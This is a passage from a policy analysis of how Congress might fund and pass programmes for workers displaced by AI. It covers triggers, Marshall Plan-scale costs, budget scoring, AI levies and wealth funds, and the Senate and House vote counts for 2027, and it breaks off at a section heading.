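| Unemployment rate | Includes those who look for work | Rises | Gives no cause |
| Unemployment plus people who want a job | Includes most of them | Rises | Erratic for small groups |
| Share of 22–25-year-olds in work | Includes all of them | Falls | Also falls when more people study |
| Time taken to find work, exposed against other occupations | Leaves out those who have never worked | Changes less if both groups suffer equally | Small samples |
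| Payroll gap for young workers in exposed jobs | Shows missing hires | Changes less if both groups suffer equally | Private data and a disputed cause |
| Employers' reports on AI | Only if reports include unfilled posts | Should not change | Employers choose what to report |

The payroll gap comes closest to what a programme for AI would need. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* already tracks it and presents such groups of workers as a possible leading indicator for the wider economy. A trigger set at a 10 per cent gap would have been active since July 2025 at the latest. It would also have committed public money based on data about one company's clients. Researchers have already changed how they calculate the gap. With data up to July 2025, the original method gave 13 per cent and the current one gives 15. A law would have to specify the formula and give a public agency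 the right to the data.

A trigger also has to suit the programme it funds. A gap in hiring should trigger help for new graduates, such as grants for employers who take on trainees. Wyden's bill includes a jobseeker allowance, which reformers designed for people with too little work history to claim benefits. The most defensible approach is to start general relief when unemployment rises, whatever the cause, and release AI-specific aid only when occupations exposed to AI also fall behind the rest.

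### Waiting or legislating in advance

When asked in June 2025 how Congress could know which policies would work in 2035, the Senate majority leader, John Thune, told Axios, "I don't think you can." He thought Congress could set basic parameters and adjust them later. AI's progress since then gives his view some support. According to Fairlie and Wu, the investor Marc Andreessen said that until December 2025 AI was not good enough to do any of the jobs that firms were cutting. If Andreessen is right, most of the evidence from 2025 was about weaker AI, and a retraining law based on it might have prepared people for the wrong jobs. Mistakes are also hard to undo once colleges, contractors and state offices depend on a programme's funding.

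But Thune was defending a freeze on state AI rules, which the House had voted to make last ten years. If nobody can know what will work in 2035, that counts at least as much against such a long freeze as against a worker programme. His preference for adjusting laws later also fits a trigger better than doing nothing, because Congress can change a threshold or let it expire.

Supporters of early action cite experience with earlier technologies. In *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), from Senator Kelly's office, former White House chief digital officer Jason Goldman says of his time building internet platforms, "I watched policy arrive years after the consequences did". The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* avoids the forecasting problem by proposing to strengthen the safety net now for people who lose a job for any reason.

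Congress can act quickly when harm is sudden. In March 2020 it passed a very large relief law within two weeks of the president declaring an emergency. A gradual slowdown in hiring doesn't create the same pressure to act at a particular time. The number of young people in jobs exposed to AI has been falling behind for more than three years, and at no point has this forced Congress to vote on a response.

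How much evidence Congress should want before funding a programme depends on what the programme costs and how much harm it would prevent. To take invented figures, suppose better computer systems for unemployment offices cost $1 billion and would prevent $10 billion of harm if large job losses came. They would be worth buying if the chance of such losses were above 10 per cent. A $100 billion programme that would prevent $200 billion of harm would be worth buying only if that chance were above 50 per cent. Economists who disagree about how likely the losses are could therefore still agree to buy the computer systems. A trigger would further lower the cost of being wrong, though budget officials would still count some expected cost.

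A trigger cannot operate until enough data have been collected. The Sahm rule, for example, can first be calculated after 15 months of figures. Extended Benefits compares each quarter with the same quarter in the two previous years. If Congress passed the Warner–Hawley bill in 2027 and companies began reporting at the start of 2028, a test that made the same comparison with their reports could not operate until 2030.

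## Working out the cost and who pays

Even with a well-designed trigger, Congress would have to decide how much to spend and where to get the money. The cost of the original Marshall Plan suggests what an AI Marshall Plan might cost.

### The Marshall Plan at today's scale

The United States spent $13.3 billion on the Marshall Plan. Four steps convert that into an equivalent effort in 2026:

1. Divide the aid by American output in 1948. Official figures quoted in *Marshall Plan as part of the GDP*, an online discussion, put output that year at $269.2 billion, so the aid equalled 4.94 per cent of it.
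2. Find output in 2026. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates costs for Congress, projected federal debt of $32.1 trillion, or 100.6 per cent of output, in *By the Numbers* (2026). Output is therefore about $31.9 trillion.
3. Take 4.94 per cent of $31.9 trillion, which is about $1.58 trillion.
4. Divide by four, which gives $394 billion a year.

This slightly overstates the effort, because the American economy grew during the plan. Output averaged $292 billion a year from 1948 to 1951, and aid averaged $3.3 billion, or 1.14 per cent of output. The same share of 2026 output is $363 billion.

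Adjusting only for inflation gives a far smaller figure. The George C. Marshall Foundation (2026) puts the whole plan at $150 billion to $170 billion in today's dollars, and GMF's *The Spirit of the Marshall Plan* puts it at just over $130 billion. These sums are roughly what the same wheat, coal and machinery would cost now. If $160 billion is right, prices have risen about twelvefold since 1948, while output in dollars has risen nearly 120-fold. The economy is therefore about ten times larger after inflation, because there are more Americans and each produces much more. Spending $160 billion today would use about a tenth as large a share of output as the plan did.

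People who call for a new Marshall Plan usually mean a national effort of similar size, so the share of output is the better measure of what they are asking for, though it is a poor measure of what workers need. At $10,000 a trainee, $394 billion would train 39 million people a year, more than the 37.1 million who work in the occupations most exposed to AI. A basic income of $1,000 a month for every adult would cost eight times that $394 billion.

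| Spending | Sum | Share of US output at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Marshall Plan at 2026 scale | $394 billion a year for four years | 1.2% a year |
| CARES Act, the pandemic relief law of March 2020 | about $2.2 trillion, mostly within a year | about 10% |
| CHIPS Act of 2022, direct funding for chip factories and research | about $53 billion over five years | 0.04% a year |
| Main federal training grants to states | about $3 billion a year | 0.01% a year |
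| Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft in 2025, much of it for AI | about $400 billion | 1.3% |

Four companies therefore invested about as much in 2025 as a Marshall-scale programme would cost each year. Congress can approve even larger sums, as it did in the CARES Act, but much of the economy had shut down at the time. Any expansion of training would start from a very low level, because the United States spends less than a fifth as much on training and employment services, relative to output, as the average advanced economy (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, 2026).

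### The federal budget in late 2026

In fiscal year 1948 the federal government took in nearly $12 billion more than it spent, so it could pay for aid to Europe out of taxes. It now runs a deficit, which CBO (2026) projected in February at $1.9 trillion for fiscal year 2026, or 5.8 per cent of output, compared with an average of 3.8 per cent over the past 50 years. CBO expected debt held by the public to grow from 101 per cent of output to 120 per cent in 2036, above the record of 106 per cent set in 1946.

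The year turned out worse, and by October CBO estimated the deficit at $2 trillion (Revell, 2026, *Federal budget deficit hits $2T as national debt costs surge*). The final Treasury figures were $7.4 trillion in spending, $5.4 trillion in revenue and a deficit of $1.99 trillion (Ma, 2026, *U.S. debt interest payments hit $3 billion a day and jumped 8%*). Net interest was $1.05 trillion, more than defence spending.

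Federal interest payments may grow faster than CBO expected. In February it already projected that they would double to $2.1 trillion a year by 2036, assuming a ten-year bond rate of 4.1 per cent in 2026. The war with Iran then pushed up oil prices and bond yields, and by mid-October the rate was above 5 per cent. About a third of the debt held by the public falls due within a year, so the Treasury will soon have to refinance it at current rates. EconoTimes' *Congressional Budget Office Puts Higher-Rate Deficit Cost at $6 Trillion* (2026) reports that CBO expects another $6 trillion of deficits through 2036 if rates stay 1.5 percentage points above the February projection.

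Congress could still borrow for a preparation programme. Borrowing suits a temporary shock, because it spreads the cost over the years in which retrained workers earn and pay taxes. But a Marshall-scale programme would raise the 2026 deficit by a fifth. Once the government had borrowed the full $1.58 trillion, interest at 5 per cent would cost $79 billion a year, more than the $53 billion the CHIPS Act provided over five years. A programme costing $10 billion a year would raise the deficit by only half a per cent, so the state of the budget is a much weaker argument against small programmes.

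### How the budget office would score a programme

CBO scores a bill by estimating how it would change federal spending and revenue compared with its baseline, a projection of the budget under current law. It uses estimates from Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation for most tax provisions. Scores for tax bills and benefit programmes usually cover ten years.

A standard score accounts for how people respond to a law, such as by claiming a new benefit, but assumes that total output and employment stay the same. For some major bills, CBO also estimates the effects on the whole economy, which is called dynamic scoring. Dynamic scoring can raise a bill's estimated cost. According to AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections*, faster growth from the 2025 tax law would reduce deficits by $280 billion over ten years, but higher interest rates would increase them by $405 billion.

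Programmes to prepare for AI score badly with the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) because its baseline forecast includes little of the harm they are meant to prevent. CBO assumes that AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the coming decade, and that unemployment will fall from 4.6 per cent in 2026 to 4.2 per cent in 2032. It would therefore credit a bill with little saving from preventing mass unemployment. Its cost estimates also leave out most of what workers would gain, because they count only money that the federal government spends or collects.

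The hypothetical computer systems for unemployment offices would cost $1 billion and prevent $10 billion of harm if large job losses came. If the chance of such losses is 20 per cent, the expected benefit is $2 billion, twice the cost. But if only a quarter of the harm would fall on the federal budget and CBO puts the chance at 4 per cent, the expected saving to the government is $100 million, and a worthwhile purchase appears as a net cost of $900 million. Even the $100 million might not count, because Congress's scorekeeping rules generally exclude savings that come from spending more on administration.

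This strictness is justified because if sponsors could choose their own forecasts, they could make any bill appear to pay for itself by assuming it would prevent an unrealistic disaster. Congress could ask CBO to publish a second estimate of what a bill would save if AI caused large job losses, without counting those savings in the official score.

CBO would score contingent spending, which starts only if something happens, using a range of possible outcomes, as it already does for farm payments that depend on crop prices. Senator Wyden's 52 weeks of benefits would therefore have an estimated cost even though unemployment never comes near 8.5 per cent in the baseline. If the extra benefits would cost $60 billion in any year above that rate, and CBO put the chance of such a year at 5 per cent in each of the next ten years, the score would be $30 billion. The actual cost would probably be nothing,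 but a crisis lasting three years would cost $180 billion.

If Congress waits for the crisis, it can designate the spending as an emergency and exempt it from the usual budget limits, as it did with pandemic relief. Sponsors who act before a crisis may have to find $30 billion in savings or taxes that they might not need if they waited. Budget rules thus add to the advantage that relief had over preparedness in Healy and Malhotra's study of voters.

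### Taxes on capital or automated work

Congress could also tax investment income more heavily. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner estimate how lightly current law would tax the investment income that AI creates:

- New investments that earn just enough to cover their financing costs face a federal rate of about 10 per cent.
- Existing assets and unusually high profits face about 28 per cent, combining corporate tax with tax on capital gains.
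- An even mix of the two gives 19 per cent, which the economists lower to 15 per cent to allow for evasion.

The richest fifth of households paid an average of 25.9 per cent of their income in federal taxes in 2022. At that rate, an extra $1 trillion of AI income would bring in $259 billion, compared with about $150 billion if it all went to capital. Congress could narrow the gap by raising the corporate tax rate, or by ending the rule that lets heirs avoid tax on gains that built up before they inherited an asset. Either change would raise money from AI without requiring a legal definition of AI. The main objection is that higher taxes discourage investment and can push it abroad.

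Even doubling corporate tax receipts would not cover the $394 billion for a Marshall-scale programme. Corporate tax raised $210 billion in the first eight months of fiscal year 2026, according to CBO's *Monthly Budget Review for May 2026* (2026). At that pace, doubling receipts would raise about another $315 billion a year.

OpenAI's April 2026 plan also raises the idea of a tax on automated labour, according to The Next Web. Such a tax would be as hard to apply as aid limited to AI layoffs, because officials would have to decide how much work software had taken from people. Brookings' *Future tax policy* warns that, while some tax reforms make sense when AI is starting to displace workers, others would be counterproductive until AI systems can act far more independently.

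The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* argues that improving the taxation of capital income would probably work better than a special tax on AI, whether the aim is to protect workers or reduce the deficit. Fortune (2026) goes further in opposing a special tax, relying on taxes that already exist. Investors may owe tax when they sell AI shares. Property tax from data centres helped Loudoun County, Virginia, lower residents' taxes in 2025, though a displaced clerk in another state would get none of that money.

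A tax on a measurable cost of AI is easier to defend than one that depends on judging whose job the software replaced. A meter can measure the strain that a data centre puts on the power grid, for example. ITEP (2026), a research group that favours higher taxes on the wealthy, includes taxes on specific costs of AI among its options. But money from a grid charge would most naturally go to the grid, and Congress would need another reason to spend it on workers.

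### The AI Horizon Fund

In *AI for America*, Senator Kelly proposes a federal trust fund financed by the largest AI companies. Their payments could be based on heavy use of public resources such as power, water and land, profits from AI-powered advertising tools, and windfalls from AI. He calls this list "a starting point for conversation", and would also consider moving money from outdated federal programmes.

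Besides training and the safety net, the fund would pay for energy and water infrastructure. Its spending would be mandatory, so it would continue without an annual appropriations vote. This would protect training from the repeated votes that put the Marshall Plan at risk, but it would not guarantee enough money. The federal highway fund works similarly, and CRFB's *CBO’s February 2026 Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) projects that it will use up its reserves by 2028.

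How much the fund could do depends on the size of the levy. If the companies it covered had $200 billion of AI revenue a year, a 5 per cent levy would raise $10 billion, enough to train a million people at $10,000 each. Raising $394 billion would take almost twice their AI revenue. A levy could therefore pay for a substantial training programme, but not one on the scale of the Marshall Plan unless the industry grew several times over.

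A levy on AI revenue would tend to raise more money as companies replaced more workers with AI. A levy on profits might raise little for years, since AI companies can grow quickly while losing money. A levy on electricity use would bring in money at once, but it could raise less as chips became more efficient, and companies would pass some of the cost on to customers. Any of these levies would leave the fund short if the AI boom ended in a crash, just when laid-off technology workers needed help.

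### A public wealth fund

If the government held 5 per cent of a company worth $1.75 trillion, its stake would be worth $87.5 billion. If the fund paid out 4 per cent of that a year, it would distribute $3.5 billion, or about $10 for each of some 342 million residents. The table shows how the result changes with the size of the stake, the number of companies and their value.

| What the fund owns | Value | Yearly payout at 4% | Per resident |
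|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of one company worth $1.75 trillion | $87.5 billion | $3.5 billion | $10 |
| 20% of that company | $350 billion | $14 billion | $41 |
| 5% of ten such companies | $875 billion | $35 billion | $102 |
| 20% of ten such companies | $3.5 trillion | $140 billion | $409 |
| 20% of ten such companies after their value triples | $10.5 trillion | $420 billion | $1,228 |

A fund that pays everyone matters only if it owns a large part of a very valuable industry. Even the fund in the last row would pay only about a tenth of a $1,000-a-month basic income. Paying every adult the full $1,000 a month would take a fund of about $80 trillion, two and a half times the country's yearly output. Raising the payout rate would not solve the problem, because a fund that regularly pays out more than it earns will shrink.

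Paying fewer people makes far more difference. The same $3.5 billion would give $10,000 each to 350,000 displaced workers, nearly twice the number who would lose jobs to AI in a year if it caused 1 per cent of American layoffs and dismissals. But a fund for displaced workers would have much less political appeal than a dividend for everyone. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, and voters there can see what they would lose if politicians spent the money on something else.

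The government would also have to acquire the shares. If it borrowed $87.5 billion at 5 per cent to buy them, it would owe about $4.4 billion a year in interest, more than the $3.5 billion payout. The fund would make money only if the shares rose in value by more than the difference. The government could instead require companies to hand over shares as a one-time tax, an idea Dynan and her colleagues cite. That would avoid the debt, but existing shareholders would bear the cost, and someone would have to decide which companies count as AI companies.

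The three economists see advantages in government share ownership over higher taxes. A later Congress could cut a tax rate more easily than it could give away shares, and companies that use accounting to avoid tax still want to increase what they pay their owners. But an active fund could interfere in business for political reasons. Budget officials might also count the shares' expected returns without allowing for risk, which would make the budget look healthier than it was. The economists suggest that Congress could begin with modest purchases, or pass a law under which purchases start when capital's part of national income passes a set level.

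### Revenue that falls as need rises

Most federal revenue depends on people having jobs. From October 2025 to May 2026, individual income and payroll taxes brought in $3.14 trillion of the government's $3.66 trillion in revenue, or 86 per cent. Widespread job losses would reduce revenue from these taxes while more people claimed benefits.

The billing clerk earning $52,000 shows how the government might lose revenue. She and her employer together pay about $8,000 a year in payroll taxes, and if she is single she pays about $4,000 in federal income tax. When software replaces her, her employer saves about $56,000 in wages and payroll tax. If all of that became taxable profit, the government would collect about $11,800 at the 21 per cent corporate rate, almost as much as the $12,000 it lost. But if the employer paid $30,000 of the savings to an AI company that owed no tax because it was deducting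 the cost of new chips, the government would collect only about $5,500 from the employer. It would then lose about $6,500 a year until the clerk found work or the AI company started paying tax.

For a million such workers, the gap would be $6.5 billion a year, not counting the cost of any help for them. Payroll taxes also fund particular programmes. Social Security's retirement fund is already due to run out in 2032, and raising corporate tax would not refill it unless Congress transferred the money.

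Tax receipts in 2026 gave little sign of lost jobs. Income and payroll taxes withheld from pay rose by 4 per cent in the first eight months of the fiscal year, but corporate tax receipts fell by 30 per cent during an investment boom. The 2025 tax law probably explains part of the fall, because it lets companies deduct the cost of equipment immediately. So the delay in collecting tax on AI profits may have begun before any loss of wages.

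ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026), from a think tank that generally favours new technology, argues that fears for the tax base are overstated. Revenue would erode, it says, only if workers' share of income fell dramatically for many years, which it considers unlikely because displaced workers find other jobs. This is a good answer to predictions of permanent decline, but a weaker one to the risk of a revenue shortfall lasting several years, because a government that has to borrow to cover the shortfall pays interest on the debt long afterwards.

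### Whether growth could pay for it

Supporters of rapid AI development reply that growth will ease pressure on the budget. The Trump administration expects annual growth of 3 per cent, rather than the 2 per cent others assume, and projects that the deficit will halve over ten years, according to the Washington Examiner's *Can AI avert the impending federal budget crisis?* (2026). "With 3% growth, we grow our way out of this," the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September.

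A long-run projection partly supports him. The Irish Times' *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (2025) describes a CBO scenario in which AI raises productivity growth by half a percentage point a year. Debt then levels off at 113 per cent of output, instead of reaching 156 per cent by 2055.

When Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner updated this calculation, the same boost lowered debt after thirty years from 175 to 136 per cent of output. But 30 of those 39 percentage points come from spending growing more slowly than the economy, and only 2 come from higher revenue relative to output. Retirees' pensions, for example, would fall further behind workers' wages. Congress has usually let much of the budget grow with the economy, so the economists warn that part of the improvement may not happen.

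How far debt falls also depends on who receives the extra income. When the boost to growth is twice as large but all the gains go to wealthy owners of capital, debt falls by 49 points. If wealthy workers share those gains, it falls by 94, because wages face higher taxes. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026) adds effects that ordinary growth models leave out. For instance, if AI helps people live longer, the government will pay more for pensions and health care, and competition in AI may raise defence spending.

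Over the next few years, the tax revenue gains from AI look small next to the deficit. Economists John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Yale Budget Lab found that rapid AI growth could raise federal revenue by up to $216 billion in 2030, according to TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026). The gain would be about twice as large if workers kept their present share of income. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) compares the $216 billion with the $2.2 trillion deficit that CBO projects for the same year, and reports that slow AI growth would barely change revenue.

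Spending the gain on workers would also use up money that the hopeful forecasts assign to reducing debt. Angelo (2026), in *AI could solve America’s $39 trillion debt crisis*, reports the Yale Budget Lab's warning that supporting displaced workers could cancel the fiscal improvement. This is a real conflict for a Marshall-scale programme, since $216 billion would cover only 55 per cent of its yearly cost. Smaller measures would use little of the money. Mittal and Manning would start their automation assistance scheme at $700 million a year, about 0.3 per cent of the $216 billion.

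## Winning the votes in Congress

A levy on AI companies, a worker fund or longer unemployment benefits would each require a federal law. Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress from January 2027 but will still need President Trump's signature, Republican votes or both.

The Democratic caucus in the Senate will have 56 members (Altimari and Lesniewski, 2026, *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska*). Democrats had won 260 House seats by 4 December, 87 more than the Republicans (Lee, 2026, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*). Runoffs on 12 December will settle the last two House seats, both in Louisiana (Skinner, 2026, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*).

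| Step | Votes needed if everyone votes | Democrats | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 260 | 42 to spare |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 short |
| Pass a reconciliation bill in the Senate | 51 | 56 | 5 to spare |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 short |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 short |

Winning both runoffs would leave Democrats 28 votes short of an override in the House.

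### Committees and the House vote

Bills go first to the committees that handle their subjects, and a preparation programme usually covers several subjects. In the Senate, the Finance Committee handles taxes and unemployment insurance, the committee on health, education, labour and pensions handles job training, and the Commerce Committee handles most rules on AI. The House divides the work similarly. Senator Kelly's AI Horizon Fund covers several of these subjects, so more than one committee would want a say in it, and each could delay it. The Constitution also requires tax bills to start in the House, so Kelly needs allies there to pass the fund's levy first.

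Senator Wyden's unemployment bill is easier to advance because almost all of it falls under the Finance Committee, which Wyden is in line to chair. Bernie Sanders is in line to lead the committee that handles job training. Together they could hold hearings and committee votes on bills to help workers without any Republican support.

A bill needs only a simple majority to pass the House, and the majority party decides which bills come up and which amendments members may offer. Michele Swers, a political scientist at Georgetown University, told Lee that small groups can "wield a lot of influence" when a majority is narrow. With 42 votes to spare, Democratic leaders can ignore a small group but not a whole wing of the party. The Congressional Progressive Caucus has had nearly 100 members, enough to defeat a bill it considers too weak.

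### Sixty votes in the Senate

Senators can filibuster a bill, which means blocking it by refusing to end debate. To end debate, supporters must file a motion for cloture, wait a day and win 60 votes, and opponents can then still use up to 30 more hours. Opponents can force supporters to do this twice, first on whether to take up the bill and then on the bill itself. A contested bill can therefore occupy the Senate for more than a week, so leaders seldom bring one up unless they expect to win.

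If the Democrats stay united, they need votes from four of the 44 Republicans. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) argues that these votes will be easier to find than ever, because the party's defeat will embolden Republicans to oppose Trump. But several of the Republicans most willing to make deals with Democrats are leaving. Susan Collins lost in November, Bill Cassidy lost his primary, and Thom Tillis and Mitch McConnell are retiring. Most of those who remain represent safely Republican states and may worry more about a primary challenger than about a Democratic opponent.

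Democratic unity is not certain either. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) contrasts two of the new senators, Adam Hamilton of Kansas, who ran as a religious moderate, and Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan, a progressive. A bill needs one more Republican vote for each Democrat who rejects it.

Democrats could also vote by simple majority to abolish the filibuster for legislation, as the Senate did for nominations in 2013 and 2017. That would gain them little on AI before January 2029, because Trump could veto whatever they passed.

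### Reconciliation

Reconciliation already lets the Senate pass some budget bills by simple majority. It works in five steps:

1. Both chambers pass a budget resolution, which does not go to the president.
2. The resolution instructs chosen committees to change spending or revenue by set amounts.
3. Those committees write their parts, and the budget committees combine them into one bill.
4. The Senate debates the bill for at most 20 hours, so opponents cannot filibuster, though they can force votes on dozens of amendments.
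5. Both chambers pass the same text by simple majority and send it to the president.

The Byrd rule limits what the bill may contain. A senator can object to any provision that does not change spending or revenue, or whose effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to its policy. The rule also excludes changes to Social Security pensions and provisions that would add to deficits after the years the bill covers. The Senate parliamentarian, a non-partisan official, advises on each objection. Keeping a provision that breaks the rule takes 60 votes.

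| Measure | Would it fit under the Byrd rule? |
|---|---|
| Levy on AI companies | Yes, because it raises revenue |
| Training paid for by the levy | Yes, if the spending does not outlast the levy |
| Longer unemployment benefits at federal expense | Yes, as in the pandemic relief law of March 2021 |
| National minimum standards for state benefits | Doubtful |
| Duty on companies to report layoffs due to AI | Probably not |
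| Independent testing of AI models | No |
| Liability for harm caused by AI | No |

Reconciliation therefore suits spending on workers much better than it suits safety rules. Using it to create an automatic trigger based on companies' reports of AI layoffs would be awkward, because Congress would probably have to require those reports in a separate law, which would need 60 votes in the Senate.

Congress used this procedure to pass the tax law of July 2025, which created the $1,000 investment accounts for newborn children and extended Pell Grants, the main federal grants for poorer students, to job-training courses as short as eight weeks. Congress did not present either provision as an AI measure, but both come closer to preparing workers than anything it passed as one.

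Republicans could pass that law because their own president wanted it. The president can veto a reconciliation bill like any other bill. In January 2016 Barack Obama vetoed one that would have repealed much of his health law, and the House failed to override him.

Reconciliation may add very little to Democrats' chances in 2027. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that Trump would sign a worker fund. If he were willing, four Republican senators would probably vote for it too; put that chance at 90 per cent. If Democrats held together, the fund would have a 9 per cent chance of becoming law by the ordinary route and a 10 per cent chance through reconciliation. The advantage would be larger if Trump accepted the fund as part of a wider budget deal that Republican senators disliked.

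### The president's signature

The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill. If all Democrats voted to override a veto, they would also need a quarter of the Republican senators and about 17 per cent of the Republicans in the House. In his first term Trump vetoed ten bills, and Congress overrode him once, on the annual defence act.

AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reports that AI legislation is unlikely to succeed while Trump is in office, because he has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules. Three days after the election, he said he would work with states that "want to become RICH" through AI.

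Hashim is more hopeful that Trump would sign a bill, because Trump hates losing and may replace the advisers who gave him bad advice, and because AI companies may soften their opposition as they prepare for a possible Democratic president. Ed Mills, who manages policy research at the financial firm Raymond James, thought a crisis could build enough support to overcome Trump's resistance. Both were discussing regulation, and Trump's position on help for workers is less clear. His administration favours skills training, so he might sign a bill that expanded apprenticeships but reject the same bill if a tax on AI companies paid for it.

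In 1948 President Truman wanted the Marshall Plan and had to win over a Congress controlled by the other party. To pass a worker programme in 2027, Democrats in Congress would instead have to win over a president from the other party. Their task would be harder than Truman's, because he needed to persuade only some of his opponents.

### Must-pass bills

Sponsors can make a measure harder to veto by attaching it to a bill the president would be very reluctant to reject. They usually choose the defence authorisation act, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades.

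The annual defense bill can include legislation on many other subjects. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has nine divisions, including a State Department act, an intelligence act, a water projects act and the Fix Our Forests Act.

Sponsors have a few chances to add a measure to the bill. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), the committee approved its version on 16 June and the House passed its own on 22 July. The committee's leaders released a negotiated text on 8 December. A senator who missed the first two versions could still ask the negotiators to add a measure, but negotiators normally consult the committees responsible for its subject and drop anything that might endanger the rest of the bill. Both chambers then vote on the whole text, so a member who wants to stop one division has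 to vote against everything else in the bill, including military pay.

A defence authorisation act is better suited to security preparation, such as testing models or protecting networks, than to wage insurance for clerks. It is also limited financially, because it mostly permits spending without providing the money.

### Appropriations

The programme then depends on appropriations, unless a law makes its spending mandatory. Congress is supposed to pass appropriations in twelve bills each year, and in the Senate these need 60 votes too. The bills are often late. The 2027 fiscal year began on 1 October 2026, but in mid-November the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) was still a discussion draft. When appropriations are late, Congress usually extends the previous year's funding for a few weeks or months, and agencies generally can't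 use that money to start anything new.

Congress may also provide much less money than it authorises. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised $15.65 billion for the National Science Foundation in 2024, but Congress appropriated $9.06 billion, 42 per cent less. Training grants would face the same risk every year unless their spending were mandatory, as in Kelly's fund. Reconciliation is a natural way to create mandatory spending.

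### What Congress passed in 2025 and 2026

The 2025–2026 Congress passed only narrow laws specifically on AI. The House approved the Take It Down Act, which bans publishing intimate images without consent, by 409 votes to 2, because almost nobody wanted to defend the practice. Congress passed the provision for a Pentagon steering committee on advanced AI as part of the annual defence act.

Congress spent far more effort on preemption, and none of these attempts had become law by early December 2026:

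| Date | Attempt to override state laws on AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | Ten-year freeze in the budget bill | Passed the House; Senate removed it |
| Late 2025 | Freeze attached to the defence bill | Left out of the final text |
| March 2026 | Four pages of White House recommendations | No law |
| June 2026 | Package with child safety and deepfake measures | No law |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, which combines preemption with safety rules | Introduced in the House |

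The Senate removed the freeze on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025. That margin greatly overstates the opposition to preemption, because many of the 99 senators still wanted a federal law to replace state ones. To satisfy the Byrd rule, Senator Ted Cruz had rewritten the freeze as a condition on federal broadband money. He then agreed a shorter freeze, with exceptions, with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a Republican who wanted to protect her state's laws for musicians and children. Blackburn withdrew from the deal, and once the freeze was certain to lose, even Cruz voted to remove it.

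The White House then tried to put the ban into a defence bill, failed, and ordered the Justice Department to go after states with their own AI protections, according to *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026), an essay by the Massachusetts Democrat who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act. Even with White House support, the defence bill was a poor way to pass a measure that divided the president's own party.

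### Why the larger bills stalled

By autumn 2026, each side's condition for a deal on AI rules was unacceptable to the other. Most industry groups and many Republicans would accept federal rules only if these replaced state laws. According to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), many Democrats considered the FRONTIER Act unacceptable because it would preempt state laws. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs disliked its preemption provisions and planned their own bill, which would create a new agency to set standards and an emergency switch for shutting down models. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is due to chair the Commerce Committee, published a framework for constant oversight of advanced AI, but it did not discuss preemption. Adam Thierer, a free-market policy analyst, replied that there would be no compromise until she was serious about preemption.

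Rivalry within the parties made it even harder to win votes. Hashim and Irwin report that Democratic leaders resented Trahan for bypassing them when she proposed the FRONTIER Act. Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were working on a separate bill, but a deal on it appeared to be a long way off.

The approaching election also gave Democrats a reason to wait, since a party that expects to control both chambers in January has little incentive to accept a weak bill before then. Some Democrats feared that Republicans would force a bill through between the election and the start of the new Congress.

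None of this explains what happened to the worker bills, which don't require anyone to settle the argument over state laws. Kelly's and Wyden's bills were introduced in the last months of a Congress whose leaders had other priorities, and neither chamber voted on them. Their failure so far is weak evidence that a majority opposes them and better evidence that the leaders who control the calendar didn't want to spend time on them.

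### Likely supporters and opponents

Gage describes factions by their beliefs and funders. The table adapts those descriptions to worker programmes and adds fiscal conservatives. The last column is an inference from each group's aims, because most of the groups have been fighting about regulation rather than worker programmes.

| Group | Main aim on AI | Likely view of a worker programme |
|---|---|---|
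| Technology investors and allied executives | One federal law in place of state laws | Would accept training, resist special taxes |
| Safety groups | Binding rules for the most advanced models | Sympathetic but busy with testing |
| Left-wing populists, including teachers' unions | Less power for AI companies | Strongest support, especially if companies pay |
| Right-wing populists | Restraints on technology companies and data centres | Support data on layoffs; divided on spending |
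| Fiscal conservatives | Lower spending and taxes | Opposed to large programmes |

Anthropic funds one political network, and OpenAI's president funds a rival one. Neither network exists mainly to pass the companies' economic plans.

Populists in both parties look like a promising coalition, though they can want very different laws. Janssen (2026), in *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*, treats the socialist senator and Trump's former strategist as allies in a growing backlash. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) found alliances across party lines and new splits within them. But a populist Republican can vote to restrict a data centre without spending any federal money. Josh Hawley and Jim Banks, both Republican senators, have sponsored bills to collect data on AI and jobs, which is much cheaper than paying benefits.

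Democrats also disagree among themselves. In January 2026, *Inside Democrats' AI division* (Axios, 2026) described a choice between a populist message about protecting workers and an approach friendlier to innovation. Advocacy groups were complaining that the leaders of a new House Democratic commission on AI had close ties to large technology companies. Seven months later, the party still had no common vision for AI, according to *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* (Axios, 2026). Axios asked nearly 20 possible presidential candidates whether they backed Sanders's call to halt the building of uncontrollable machines, and only one answered directly (*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, 2026).

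### What campaign money bought

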